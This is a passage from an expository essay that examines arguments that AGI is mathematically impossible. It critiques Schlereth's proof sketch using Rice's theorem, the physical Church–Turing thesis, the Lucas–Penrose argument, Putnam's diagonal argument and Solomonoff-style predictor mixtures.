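(ℓ − 1) ℓ (ℓ + 1) (ℓ + 2),

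where ℓ is larger for finer patterns. The factor is zero when ℓ is 0 or 1, so both structures lose the same coarsest patterns.

Farmer reasons that one genuine case is enough to refute a universal claim of impossibility. He acknowledges that, in this case, a person supplied the search strategy, text in the figure may have given hints, and the first checks took place in the same workflow that produced the idea. Nobody has independently replicated the result. Farmer has designed a benchmark of thirty figures to test the ability under controlled conditions but has not yet published results.

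He also limits his claim to "identity abduction", the discovery that two apparently different structures are the same, and excludes hypotheses about causes and mechanisms. The narrower claim may still cover Zahavy's main example. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that the equivalence principle can be read as an identity between inertial mass, which resists acceleration, and gravitational mass.

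They also report a public reply to Zahavy by a writer named Zheng-Xin, who notes that Feynman later reached the equations of general relativity by a different route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, represented gravity by a massless particle called the graviton, and derived the equations largely by deduction. This shows that the axioms of one theory can follow from the premises of another, but not that Einstein could have taken the same route in 1915, before quantum field theory existed.

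### The cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that language models lack something needed for abduction, but they don't think it is a body. Their example is Max Planck in 1900. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate more and more energy at higher and higher frequencies, giving an infinite total. Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

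E = hν,

where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. At high frequencies, a single unit is larger than the energy that heat usually makes available, so little radiation comes out and the total stays finite. He needed no imagined lift to get there.

Balani and Panda suggest that a system can invent a new axiom only if keeping a false one becomes costly. They write this condition as

∂E_cost / ∂ε > 0,

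which means that the physical cost of an operation rises with ε, the error in its output. They argue that a transformer with fixed weights does not meet the condition, because it uses no more energy to produce a wrong token than a right one.

As evidence, they cite experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin on the entropy of language models' token probabilities, which measures how unsure a model is about the next token. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered every question about established results, but only 17% of those that required causal reasoning far beyond its likely training data. Its entropy differed by 0.011 nats (about 0.016 bits) between the two sets, so it was about equally confident on both.

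The history supports their case less than they suggest. Planck first fitted a formula to new measurements and then looked for a theory to justify it, and the physicist Paul Ehrenfest coined the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" only in 1911. The infinite prediction was therefore probably not what led Planck to his new axiom.

Balani and Panda's mathematical argument also has a gap. They prove that a model's weights, its sampling temperature and the preceding text together determine the entropy, and they infer that the entropy does not depend on whether the text goes beyond the training data. But the text is one of the inputs, so a model could well be less certain when the text is unfamiliar. Gamal Eldin found that certain models, including Llama and GPT-4o-mini, were not less certain on unfamiliar text, but this finding is limited to those models and tasks and does not follow from the design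 of transformers.

The energy argument also depends on what counts as part of the system. A single transformer step uses the same energy whether its output is right or wrong, but a program that keeps calling the transformer until an answer passes a test uses more energy when answers fail. Balani and Panda propose building hardware in which errors consume energy and checking whether it produces better hypotheses, but they have not run the test. They also restrict their claim to the physical sciences.

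### No fixed standpoint

Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, thinks the obstacle is fixedness, whether in a machine or a person. *No Fixed Frame Is Enough* (Spivack, 2026) builds on diagonal arguments, such as the proof about halting. A basic diagonal argument starts with an infinite list of infinite rows of 0s and 1s and makes a new row by flipping the first digit of row one, the second digit of row two, and so on. The new row differs from every row on the list in at least one place, so the list was incomplete.

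Spivack applies this to systems that model themselves and concludes that no such system can contain a complete model of itself. In another result, he describes a fixed law that generates an endless series of phases, and no single explanatory standpoint from a specified class is adequate to all of them. He self-published these theorems, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean. He considers a trained model with frozen weights to be one more fixed standpoint, even if the model is made larger. He also argues that compression cannot serve as the test of a good new frame.

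These arguments give people no advantage over machines, because a person's outlook at any given moment is fixed too. Spivack rejects the Lucas–Penrose argument, which tries to use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to place human minds above machines. His theorem about self-models also falls well short of establishing a limit on science, because physicists have changed conceptual frames even though no one has a complete model of their own mind.

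The way past the limit has been known since 1939, when Alan Turing studied what happens when a theory is extended over and over. Gödel had proved that a consistent theory T₀ with computable axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, a statement usually written Con(T₀). Turing's idea was to add that statement as an axiom:

T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on.

If the theories remain consistent, each one proves something that the previous one could not. After all the finite stages, one can combine them into a single theory and start again. The logician Solomon Feferman developed this continuation in 1962. Writing down the next axiom takes no insight, so a program can do it.

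This bears on Schlereth's second barrier. The symbols Σ stay the same, but the rules R gain an axiom that was not among them and could not be proved from them. Under Schlereth's corollary, a system cannot construct a frame with even one new rule. He could answer that the instruction to add consistency statements was already part of the system's rules. But by that standard, everything a program produces was already inside its frame, so the corollary no longer limits what the program can do.

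Feferman and Clifford Spector showed, also in 1962, that some ways of continuing the procedure forever still miss truths of arithmetic, and that the outcome depends on how one labels the infinite stages. New consistency statements are also a narrow kind of novelty, very different from the idea that time is relative. Spivack claims only that the series never has to end. For discovery in general, he thinks a system must also detect where its frame fails, treat the frame as something it can change, and test the change against something outside it. People can constantly make such tests by living in the world, while a frozen model can do so only when someone supplies the outside contact. He regards this as a missing feedback loop that engineers can build.

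Spivack finds support in the mathematics of 2026. AI systems have been producing proofs at an unprecedented rate, including a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, yet the mathematician Terence Tao reports that mathematical progress has not accelerated to match. Spivack explains this with a distinction of Tao's. AI has made it much faster to generate and verify proofs, but not to digest them, which means understanding a result well enough to explain it and build on it. In Spivack's view, digestion is what changes a frame and lets mathematicians pose new questions. But slow digestion would also delay results that need no new frame, so Tao's observation does not by itself show that frames are the bottleneck. Spivack also argues that AI has broken new ground where results are easy to check, as in Go, but he thinks it struggles to judge which strange idea deserves two years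 of work before any check is available.

Landgrebe and Smith and Roli and colleagues are the only ones here who, like Schlereth, aim at every algorithm as such.

| Argument | Missing ingredient | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | A mathematical model that can predict a complex system | All algorithms |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Enough time to find a human-like program from data | All methods of learning from data |
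| Roli and colleagues | Self-maintenance, and with it goals and the ability to find new uses | All algorithms, including those that control robots |
| Zahavy | Physical experience, real or simulated, from which to form axioms | Current language models |
| Balani and Panda | A physical cost that grows with error | Transformers with fixed weights |
| Spivack | A way to revise the frame and test the revision against the world | Any fixed frame, human or machine |

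## The opposing view that any such limit binds people too

Many of Schlereth's critics object before they reach his proof. Under ICBTheory's post *AGI is Mathematically Impossible 2*, the commenter like_any_other asked, "So does the human brain transcend math, or are humans not generally intelligent?" Anyone who argues that no algorithm can be generally intelligent faces this dilemma.

If human thought is computable, some program could give the answers a person gives. A limit on all algorithms would then apply to people too, so it wouldn't stop a machine from reaching human level.

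If human thought is not computable, a limit on algorithms might separate people from machines. But showing that human thought is not computable would be a remarkable discovery about brains, and it would need evidence from neuroscience or physics. Schlereth's theorem can't provide that evidence, because it concerns computable policies and has no premise about people.

Another commenter, kelseyfrog, reached the same point through the definition of AGI as algorithmic, autonomous, general and competent. Humans are the standard for the last three, so the only open question is whether they are algorithmic. If they were not, even at the level of physics, kelseyfrog thought human cognition would have to be supernatural. That goes too far, because an uncomputable mechanism could be physical. A commenter named Veen noted under ICBTheory's July post that it would be consistent to hold that such a mechanism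 underlies human intelligence.

Even then, engineers might build a machine that uses the same mechanism. Schlereth could accept this because his claim covers only algorithmic systems. But "AGI is impossible" would then mean only that AGI needs a different kind of hardware.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a precise definition of what a person can work out by following rules mechanically. In effect, Turing claimed that a Turing machine can compute anything that a clerk with unlimited paper and patience could compute from exact instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand this claim, which concerns step-by-step methods and does not imply that a brain can do only what a Turing machine can.

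The critics need a stronger claim, the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can simulate every physical process to any needed accuracy. The philosopher Jack Copeland discusses a related thesis that he calls the "maximality thesis". *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) describes it as the claim that Turing machines can compute every function that any machine can generate from a finite input and a finite program. Copeland points out that this claim is false of some machines in possible worlds.

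The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describe a Zeno machine, which carries out one operation in half a time unit, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth and so on, completing infinitely many operations in one unit. It could solve the halting problem by running any program for infinitely many steps and checking whether it had stopped. Logic alone doesn't forbid such a machine, so anything that rules it out must come from physics.

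The evidence from physics mostly favours the thesis. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, treat the thesis as a separate claim about each physical theory. A computer made of colliding billiard balls can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. So can a quantum computer, although physicists expect it to solve some problems much faster.

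General relativity looks like an exception. Its equations permit spacetimes in which a computer travels along a path of infinite duration while an observer waits only a finite time. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts. If the observer has received no signal by the end of the wait, the program never halts. In theory, rotating, electrically charged black holes have this structure.

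Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects defeat the scheme. In the simplest case, which uses ordinary flat spacetime, the observer gains time on the computer by accelerating, as the travelling twin does in the twin paradox. But an accelerating observer experiences empty space as warm, a phenomenon called the Unruh effect. If the observer can survive temperatures up to T, the factor α by which the computation speeds up over the observer's own time τ obeys

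ln α ≤ πTτ,

in units where the speed of light, the reduced Planck constant and Boltzmann's constant all equal 1. At room temperature, the right-hand side is about 10¹⁴ for every second, so the bound would hardly trouble an engineer. But it is finite, and running a program for any finite time can't show that the program will never halt. Borsten and Kim find similar bounds in other spacetimes, on the assumption that the observer has a body and does not consist purely of information.

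According to *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), anyone who claims that no algorithm can simulate the universe must show that physical processes need more than a Turing machine, and nobody has shown that any proposed device with such power could be built. The question would be hard to settle by observation alone. If a mysterious box answered a thousand halting questions correctly, a program that stored those thousand answers in a table could do the same. Showing that the box did more than a Turing machine can would require a well-tested theory of how it worked.

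Randomness is the most obvious thing in physics that a program lacks. No program can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but a simulation can draw random numbers with the right probabilities. The simulated person would then be a possible person rather than an exact copy of an actual one. Random numbers would not let a program solve the halting problem, because Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that adding a fair coin to a Turing machine does not enlarge the set of functions it can reliably compute.

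In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject the argument from physics that AGI is possible, although they call their position a version of strict materialism. They respond to the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finitely realizable physical system. They object, correctly, that this is a conjecture. They add that nobody could ever obtain what simulating a brain would require, namely its equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings.

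A function is computable if a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Human thought could therefore be computable even though nobody is likely to measure a brain particle by particle. Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known, which brings them close to accepting that human thought is computable. To show that AGI is impossible, they must then rule out every other way of finding a suitable program, including training, and the number of particles in a brain doesn't rule those out.

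Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one course of events and could not forecast an open environment. But people can't forecast one either. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to such environments without preparation, and an exact simulation would share that ability.

### Schlereth's replies

In the June discussion, like_any_other asked why the proof does not apply to humans, since the same physical laws bind humans and computers. Schlereth, writing as ICBTheory, replied that "physical laws obviously allow more than algorithmic cognition and problem solving." He added that people innovate quite often, so no law forbids it. When another commenter suggested that people have some kind of algorithm for deciding what is true, he answered that whatever they have "cannot possibly be something algorithmic".

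He does not think he has to explain what it is. In the same discussion, he wrote that his proof requires only that algorithms cannot change frames and that people evidently have done so. He considers how people do it an interesting but separate question.

This is reasonable up to a point, because people often know that something happens long before they know how. The history of physics shows that people moved from Newton's frame to Einstein's, but not that they did so by non-algorithmic means. Schlereth infers the non-algorithmic means from his theorem, so he can't also use them as evidence that the theorem doesn't apply to people. His claim about physical law has the same weakness, since no accepted physical theory is known to allow a brain to do more than algorithms can.

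Kelseyfrog accused Schlereth of dodging the issue, quoting a passage from his paper in which he sets aside whether the world itself is an algorithm and takes the fallible human as his point of reference. Schlereth responded by attacking the idea of a perfect map of reality, asking whether the map would include itself and what anyone would compare it to. But a simulated brain only has to be accurate enough for the simulated person to think roughly as well as a real one, which doesn't require a perfect map of reality.

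Underneath the argument, both sides accept the same conditional:

If no algorithm can change frames, and people do change frames, then human thought is not algorithmic.

Schlereth accepts both conditions and concludes that human thought is not algorithmic. A critic named mkl, commenting on ICBTheory's July post, argued that it is, because a computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, even at the subatomic level. Since people are nonetheless generally intelligent, mkl concluded that Schlereth's starting assumptions cannot all be true.

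Both inferences are valid, so choosing between them depends on whether Schlereth's theorem or the physical Church–Turing thesis has stronger support. A sound proof of the theorem would outweigh the thesis, which is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. But Schlereth's proof sketch has a gap, because Rice's theorem rules out a general test for successful policies, not the policies themselves. Until someone closes that gap, the critics have the stronger argument.

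One could also deny that people change frames in the sense Schlereth means. Relativity might be a new arrangement of ideas that physicists already had. The barrier could then hold for everyone, including Einstein, and would again not rule out human-level AGI.

Schlereth concedes that human logic could not derive relativity from Newton's physics either, but the lack of a logical derivation doesn't show that no algorithm could arrive at relativity. The program mkl describes would simulate a person, including their hunches, moods and mistakes, rather than reason from Newton's laws. Its rules would describe how particles move or how neurons fire, and those rules could stay the same while the simulated physicist gave up the idea of absolute time.

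Johannes Jaeger and his colleagues also hold that organisms are not computational, but their reasons concern self-maintenance and do not come from Schlereth's theorem.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The best-known attempt to show independently that human thought is not computable comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). They start from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and the argument goes like this:

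1. Suppose a program F lists every statement of arithmetic that mathematicians can establish, and never lists a statement together with its negation. In other words, F is consistent.
2. Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F never lists G.
3. If F did list G, this would be a fact about a finite computation, and F could establish it. F would then also list the negation of G, which would make F inconsistent. So F never lists G.
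4. It follows that G is true, and mathematicians who follow this reasoning can see that it is true.
5. They have now established a statement that F does not list, although F was supposed to list all of them. So no such program exists.

eigenron, in *The Godelian Mind*, illustrates the fourth step with Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Mathematicians recognise that its Gödel sentence is true by reasoning from outside the system that the axioms are consistent. Penrose regards this as an act of understanding that no algorithm could perform, and he thinks such acts occur far beyond mathematics.

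*No Fixed Frame Is Enough* credits the standard reply to Hilary Putnam, George Boolos, Solomon Feferman and Stewart Shapiro. The reply is that the reasoning in the list shows only that G is true if F is consistent. F can prove this conditional too, if it contains enough arithmetic. To assert G itself, mathematicians have to know that F is consistent.

Mathematicians have good grounds for believing that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. But a program that starts from the stronger axioms of set theory can prove this too, and can therefore prove Peano Arithmetic's Gödel sentence, so people have no advantage in this case. F is different because it is meant to capture everything mathematicians can establish. It might be a program too large for anyone to examine in full, and trusting it would be risky. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, believed that his system was consistent until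 Bertrand Russell sent him a contradiction in 1902. Anyone who had claimed before then to see that the system's Gödel sentence was true would have been relying on the false belief that the system was consistent.

This is why Spivack concedes that such limits apply equally to people and machines.

Penrose replies that mathematicians make mistakes but can recognise and correct them, so the argument should be about what they could establish in principle. In *Shadows of the Mind*, he also gives a version that does not require anyone to inspect F and find it consistent. Suppose I discover that F captures my own mathematical abilities. Because I trust my methods, I must believe that F proves only truths, and that F combined with the statement "I am F" does too. I must then accept the combined system's Gödel sentence, which the system can't prove. This contradicts the assumption that F captures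 my abilities, because the combined system should then prove everything I can establish from "I am F".

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that people know their own methods are sound. A reasoner that can prove its own methods are sound reaches a contradiction whether or not it is a machine. Even if Penrose's version worked, it would show only that people can't know which programs they are, and they might still be programs.

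Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), which defends Lucas and Penrose, grants much of this. It treats their case that people are not Turing-computable as a real argument, but acknowledges that it depends on strong assumptions about ideal mathematical insight. Those who think the mind is a mechanism can avoid the conclusion by rejecting those assumptions. Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve, but he did not claim to have proved which.

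Schlereth insists that his argument is not Penrose's, and he does not rely on Penrose's speculation about quantum physics in the brain. But he needs the same conclusion about people. Penrose at least offers a separate argument for it and a testable physical hypothesis, namely that undiscovered laws of quantum gravity are non-computable and that brains use them. Confirming this hypothesis would refute the physical Church–Turing thesis.

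### Human-level and optimal performance

Part of the disagreement arises because Schlereth uses two standards. He defines AGI by human-level performance, but his theorem compares a policy π with the best possible answer, Φ(x), and does not refer to human performance.

On the optimal reading, the theorem would prove that every program misses the best answer by a wide margin on some problem. A commenter named jhanschoo thought this might be true "in a not very meaningful sense", because any policy must be bad at some tasks if there are infinitely many and each has a demanding threshold. The commenter also pointed out that people have never made near-optimal decisions on infinitely many tasks either, since they don't do infinitely many tasks.

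To rule out human-level AGI, Schlereth would have to prove something else. Let h(x) be the answer that a particular capable person would give to x. He would need to show that every program π does worse than this person on at least one problem:

Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) > Loss(h(x), Φ(x)).

If h is computable, one of the available programs computes it and never does worse than the person, so this claim is false. A proof of the claim would therefore first have to show that h is not computable, and h does not appear in Schlereth's theorem.

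According to mmschlereth, the main difference between people and machines is that an algorithm can only work out decidable problems, whereas people reach decisions on non-computable ones and "may still be wrong". This applies two standards, since people succeed by giving any answer while algorithms have to give the right one. If wrong answers are acceptable, a program can decide too. Jhanschoo suggested giving it a supply of "fuel" and letting it answer at random when the fuel ran out. Schlereth imagines an AI struggling to answer a wife's question about her weight, but it could give its best reply after five seconds. In June 2025, the commenter ben_w observed that ChatGPT, asked such a question, "just gives an answer".

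For actual people, one can show that h is computable without simulating any physics. A person who lives to 100 will hear and read only a finite amount. If the senses can distinguish only finitely many stimuli, the number of possible life histories is finite, so a table could list a reply that the person might give at each point in each history. Every finite table is computable. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981 to argue that it would not be intelligent, however well it talked, but Schlereth defines AGI by performance.

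No such table would fit in the observable universe, so nobody could build one. But it does show that a strict claim about algorithms of every size can't rule out AGI if AGI means matching what a person does in a lifetime. A useful impossibility proof would have to cover programs that are small enough to run and that someone could find. Van Rooij and colleagues attempt this with their argument about learning time, whereas the Infinite Choice Barrier doesn't limit a program's size or address how anyone would search for it.

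## Whether undecidability means that no program can succeed

Schlereth's proof sketch starts from Rice's theorem, a limit on checking programs, and concludes that there is a limit on what programs can do. Whether the theorem supports that conclusion depends on exactly what Henry Gordon Rice proved when he published it in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

Number all possible programs, and write φ_x for the function that program number x computes. This function may be partial, meaning that the program never finishes on some inputs and gives no answer there. A property P of such functions is non-trivial if at least one computable function has it and at least one lacks it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the theorem in this form:

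If P is a non-trivial property of partial computable functions, then no program can decide, for every x, whether φ_x has P.

The property has to concern what a program computes, not its text. A program can easily check whether another program is under a hundred lines long.

The proof uses the halting problem. Let P be the property of computing the doubling function, which turns n into 2n, and suppose that a program R could always recognise it. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program N that does the following with a number n:

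1. Run M on w.
2. If M finishes, ignore its result and return 2n.

If M halts on w, then N doubles every number. If M runs forever, N never reaches the second step and computes nothing. R's output on N would therefore show whether M halts on w. This works for any M and w, so R would solve the halting problem, which means R cannot exist.

The same construction, with a different program in the second step, works for other properties that the function with no values lacks. If that function has the property, one applies the argument to the opposite property.

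So whether a program computes the doubling function is undecidable. Yet a program that doubles numbers takes one line to write, and anyone who reads it can see that it works. The theorem rules out a single method that correctly decides, for every program, whether it doubles numbers. Such a method would have to handle a program that returns 2n unless n is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, in which case it returns 0. This program doubles every number if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is true.

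### From checking to doing

Schlereth needs the second of these two statements, but Rice's theorem can give him only the first:

- No program can judge correctly, for every policy π, whether π always stays within ε of the best answer.
- No computable policy π always stays within ε of the best answer.

No program can decide whether an arbitrary program is a correct compiler, a tool that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues nevertheless wrote CompCert, a compiler for the language C, together with a proof that its translations preserve the meaning of the original code. They designed CompCert so that they could prove it correct, so they didn't need a method that works for all compilers.

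A more serious problem is that Schlereth's proof sketch can use Rice's theorem only if a successful policy exists, yet it concludes that none does. The theorem applies only to non-trivial properties, so it covers "always stays within ε of the best answer" only if some computable function has that property. If none did, the property would be trivial, and a program could decide it by answering "no" every time.

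He could avoid the contradiction by reading "semantically non-trivial" more loosely, to mean only that the loss depends on what a policy computes. But then Rice's theorem would not necessarily apply.

### A policy that always answers 0

Schlereth's proof is flawed, and the following counterexample shows that its conclusion is also false under the stated assumptions. The counterexample does not come from a published critique, but it is short enough for a reader to check in full.

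Let X be the set of programs that never halt. No program can list all the members of X, so X is "irreducibly infinite" in Schlereth's sense. Let the right answer Φ(x) be 0 for every x in X, and let the loss be the distance between the policy's answer and the right one:

Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) = |π(x) − Φ(x)|.

The policy that answers 0 to everything is computable and always finishes. The loss has no upper limit and depends only on the answers a policy gives. This policy meets the standard, while a policy that always answers 1,000 misses it when ε is 10. All three assumptions hold, but the policy that answers 0 has zero loss on every problem in X.

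Schlereth's theorem does not assume the features of his examples, where contexts depend on further contexts and choices redefine success. He presents those features as a description of where the barrier appears, so the theorem still covers this problem even if he objects that it is trivial and unlike his examples. A policy can also solve a version with a less trivial answer. If Φ(x) is the number of characters in the program x, the policy can count them without knowing whether x ever halts.

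The counterexample works because a policy has to answer the problems it receives but doesn't have to list the whole set. There are also sets of problems that are easy to list but that no program can answer in full. An example is computing the busy beaver function S(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, for every n. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts.

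Suppose some program π always came within ε of S(n). To find out whether a machine with n states halts on a blank tape, one could run it for π(n) + ε steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would. That would solve the blank-tape halting problem, which is also undecidable. So for every margin ε, every computable policy misses S(n) by more than ε for some n.

This statement has the same form as Schlereth's theorem, and it is true even though a program can list the whole numbers. The failure arises because Φ is not computable. To repair his theorem, Schlereth would have to assume that no computable policy stays close to Φ, but that is what he set out to prove. He would then need to show that the assumption holds for decisions people care about, such as how to answer a question about someone's weight or what to do with a failing company, and his examples don't show this. The busy beaver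 function doesn't separate machines from people either, since by 2024, after six decades of work, mathematicians had established only its first five values.

### Problems that nobody could write down

Schlereth's assumption about the problem space X changes during his argument. In the theorem, X is not recursively enumerable, but when he describes where the barrier appears, he calls the input space "non-enumerable" and says that it is uncountably infinite. The set of programs that never halt is not recursively enumerable, but it is countable, because every program is a finite text and one can list all finite texts by length and then alphabetically. Rice's theorem also concerns a countable set of inputs.

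An uncountable space contains more problems than there are finite texts, so most of the problems have no finite description. Real numbers are the usual example, since most have endless decimals that follow no rule. A program can still work with real numbers by reading their digits one at a time. It can double any real number to any requested accuracy, so an uncountable input space does not by itself prevent a program from succeeding.

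A program still can't answer every question. If it reads 0.0000…, it can never be sure that the number is exactly zero, because the next digit might be a 1. A person reading the digits has the same difficulty. People take in only a finite amount of information, so they can act only on a finite description of any problem, even in an uncountable space. A program could receive the same description.

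### How often a program must fail

A result close to Schlereth's theorem is true. If every finite text has a right answer and the function that gives the right answers is not computable, every program that always answers is wrong on infinitely many texts. If a program were wrong on only 500 texts, someone could add a table with the correct answers for those texts. The corrected program would compute the function, which is impossible.

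A program that makes mistakes infinitely often may still make them rarely. For example, suppose the right answer for each positive integer is 0, except at the powers of two. At 2^k, it is 1 if the kth program halts and 0 if it does not. No program gets every answer right, but one that always answers 0 makes at most ten mistakes in the first 1,000 numbers and at most 20 in the first million, and its success rate approaches 100%.

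An impossibility result of this kind therefore says little about performance unless it comes with a rate of failure.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

The strongest result of this type concerns learning. In *"Degree of Confirmation" and Inductive Logic* (1963), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. His construction takes a program that predicts the next bit in a series of 0s and 1s, and uses it to build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the program's prediction.

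Suppose the program predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and predicts 0 in a tie. The first eight steps go like this:

| Step | Bits seen so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 10101 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 101010 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1010101 | 1 | 0 |

The program is wrong all eight times and would be wrong forever. The sequence 10101010… is computable, because running the program and reversing each prediction produces it. The same construction works against any predictor that always gives an answer. If the predictor gives probabilities, the next bit is the one to which it assigns a lower probability.

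A child would notice this pattern at once, and a program that always predicts a change from the last bit would get every bit right after the first. But the same construction also produces a sequence that this second program always gets wrong. If it starts by guessing 0, the sequence is 11111111…, which the first program predicts correctly after one mistake.

So every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. But no computable sequence makes every predictor fail, because the program that generates a sequence can predict it perfectly. Putnam's argument rules out a universal learner, but it does not identify any pattern that people can learn and programs can't.

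Shane Legg, whose measure of intelligence averages over all computable environments, showed in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that every computable predictor has one of these bad sequences that is not much more complex than the predictor itself. The complexity of a sequence or predictor here is the length of the shortest program for it. Legg also showed that for any level of complexity, some computable predictor eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence up to that level, but that predictor must itself be about that complex. A powerful general learner in this sense is therefore possible, but its program must be long.

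Modern AI systems are long programs. A model whose weights take up a terabyte is about eight trillion bits long, so Legg's bound allows it to learn an enormous range of patterns but does not guarantee that it will learn any of them. Legg also proved that, for any given formal system, predictors above a certain complexity may be powerful without anyone being able to prove it in that system.

### No free lunch

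The "no free lunch" theorems seem to support a more pessimistic conclusion. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for optimisation in 1997. In the learning version, all methods have the same expected error on unseen cases, averaged equally over every possible pattern.

The 256 eight-bit sequences show why. After any beginning, half of the remaining possibilities continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so every prediction is right in exactly half of the cases. Averaged over all 256 sequences, each method gets four of the eight bits right. The program in the table gets none right on 10101010 and all eight right on 00000000.

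*The Relativity of AGI* uses this result to argue that a learning method can be general only relative to the tasks it faces. A method does well on some tasks because its inductive bias favors their patterns, and the same bias makes it do badly on others. This is correct, and a good reason to reject claims that a system could learn every possible task.

It is not a reason to think that machines can't learn what people learn. Giving all sequences equal weight assumes that the bits are fair coin tosses, which nobody can predict. If the world were like that, people couldn't learn either. They can learn because the world has regularities and their biases suit many of them. For example, someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far is relying on a bias towards patterns that continue. For AGI, the question is whether a program can have biases that suit the same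 world, which the theorems do not address.

### Combining predictors

Another result is positive and, unlike the theorems about averages, applies to each individual sequence. A program can run several prediction methods, give each a starting weight, and shift weight towards the ones that do well, so it doesn't have to choose one method in advance.

To measure success, let each method assign a probability to the next bit. If the bit that appears had probability p, the method loses log₂(1/p) bits. It loses 1 bit if it gave the correct answer a probability of 1/2, and about 0.15 bits if it gave it 90%. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence s is

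M(s) = w₁p₁(s) + w₂p₂(s) + …,

where p₁(s) is the probability that the first method gave to s, w₁ is its starting weight, and the weights add up to 1. None of the terms is negative, so M(s) is at least as large as any one of them:

M(s) ≥ wᵢpᵢ(s).

Taking logarithms gives the guarantee:

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of method i + log₂(1/wᵢ).

Suppose two methods each start with a weight of 1/2, and both give 50% to each value of the first bit. After that, the first method gives 90% to a change from the last bit, and the second gives 90% to the prediction in the table. On the sequence 10101010, the first method is right seven times and the second is wrong seven times. Each of these seven bits multiplies the ratio of their weights by nine, so the first method ends with nearly five million times the weight of the second. The first method loses about 2.1 bits in total, and the mixture loses about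 3.1. The extra bit comes from not knowing at the start which method was better.

The mixture's extra loss grows slowly as more methods are added. If a method has a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the mixture's total loss is at most 20 bits more than that method's, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.00002 bits each. Schlereth suggested that algorithms collapse when uncertainty reaches about 20 bits, or a million equally likely outcomes. That is uncertainty about outcomes rather than methods, but the guarantee shows that a program can begin with a million equally weighted hypotheses and still learn which one works.

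The mixture does well only if at least one method on the list does well. The guarantee covers only predictions, so it does not protect a system that makes an irreversible mistake while still learning.

Putnam's argument also applies to the mixture. Suppose a program could list every computable predictor. Another program could then combine them all, and Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence on which the mixture loses about one bit at every step. Because the sequence is computable, some predictor on the list would predict it perfectly. If that predictor's starting weight were 2⁻²⁰, the mixture could never lose more than 20 bits, but after 30 steps it would have lost about 30. So no program can list every computable predictor.

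Ray Solomonoff proposed a way around this in 1964. His mixture uses all programs, including those that get stuck and stop producing output. Each has a weight of 2^(−length), so shorter programs count for more:

M(s) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with s.

(The usual definition counts only the minimal programs, so that the sum stays finite.) The mixture would learn any computable sequence, with a total prediction loss of no more than about the length of the shortest program that generates it. Hutter's AIXI uses a mixture of the same kind to choose its actions.

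However, no program can calculate M(s). One can run all programs in turn and add each program's weight once its output begins with s. The total never falls, and it gets closer to M(s). But no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far will eventually print s, so one never knows how much weight is still missing. Predicting the next bit is harder still. The probability that it is 1 is the ratio M(s1)/M(s), where s1 is s followed by a 1. Both totals may keep rising, so estimates of the ratio may go up and down without any sign of when to stop calculating.

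The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2019) concludes that this proposal does not overcome Putnam's objection, because diagonalisation defeats the strategy behind it as well. So no mechanical learner is perfect, but there are computable mixtures over longer and longer lists, each of which can learn everything the previous one could, though slightly less efficiently. Human-level performance requires only a long enough list.

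### What Rice's theorem does show about AGI

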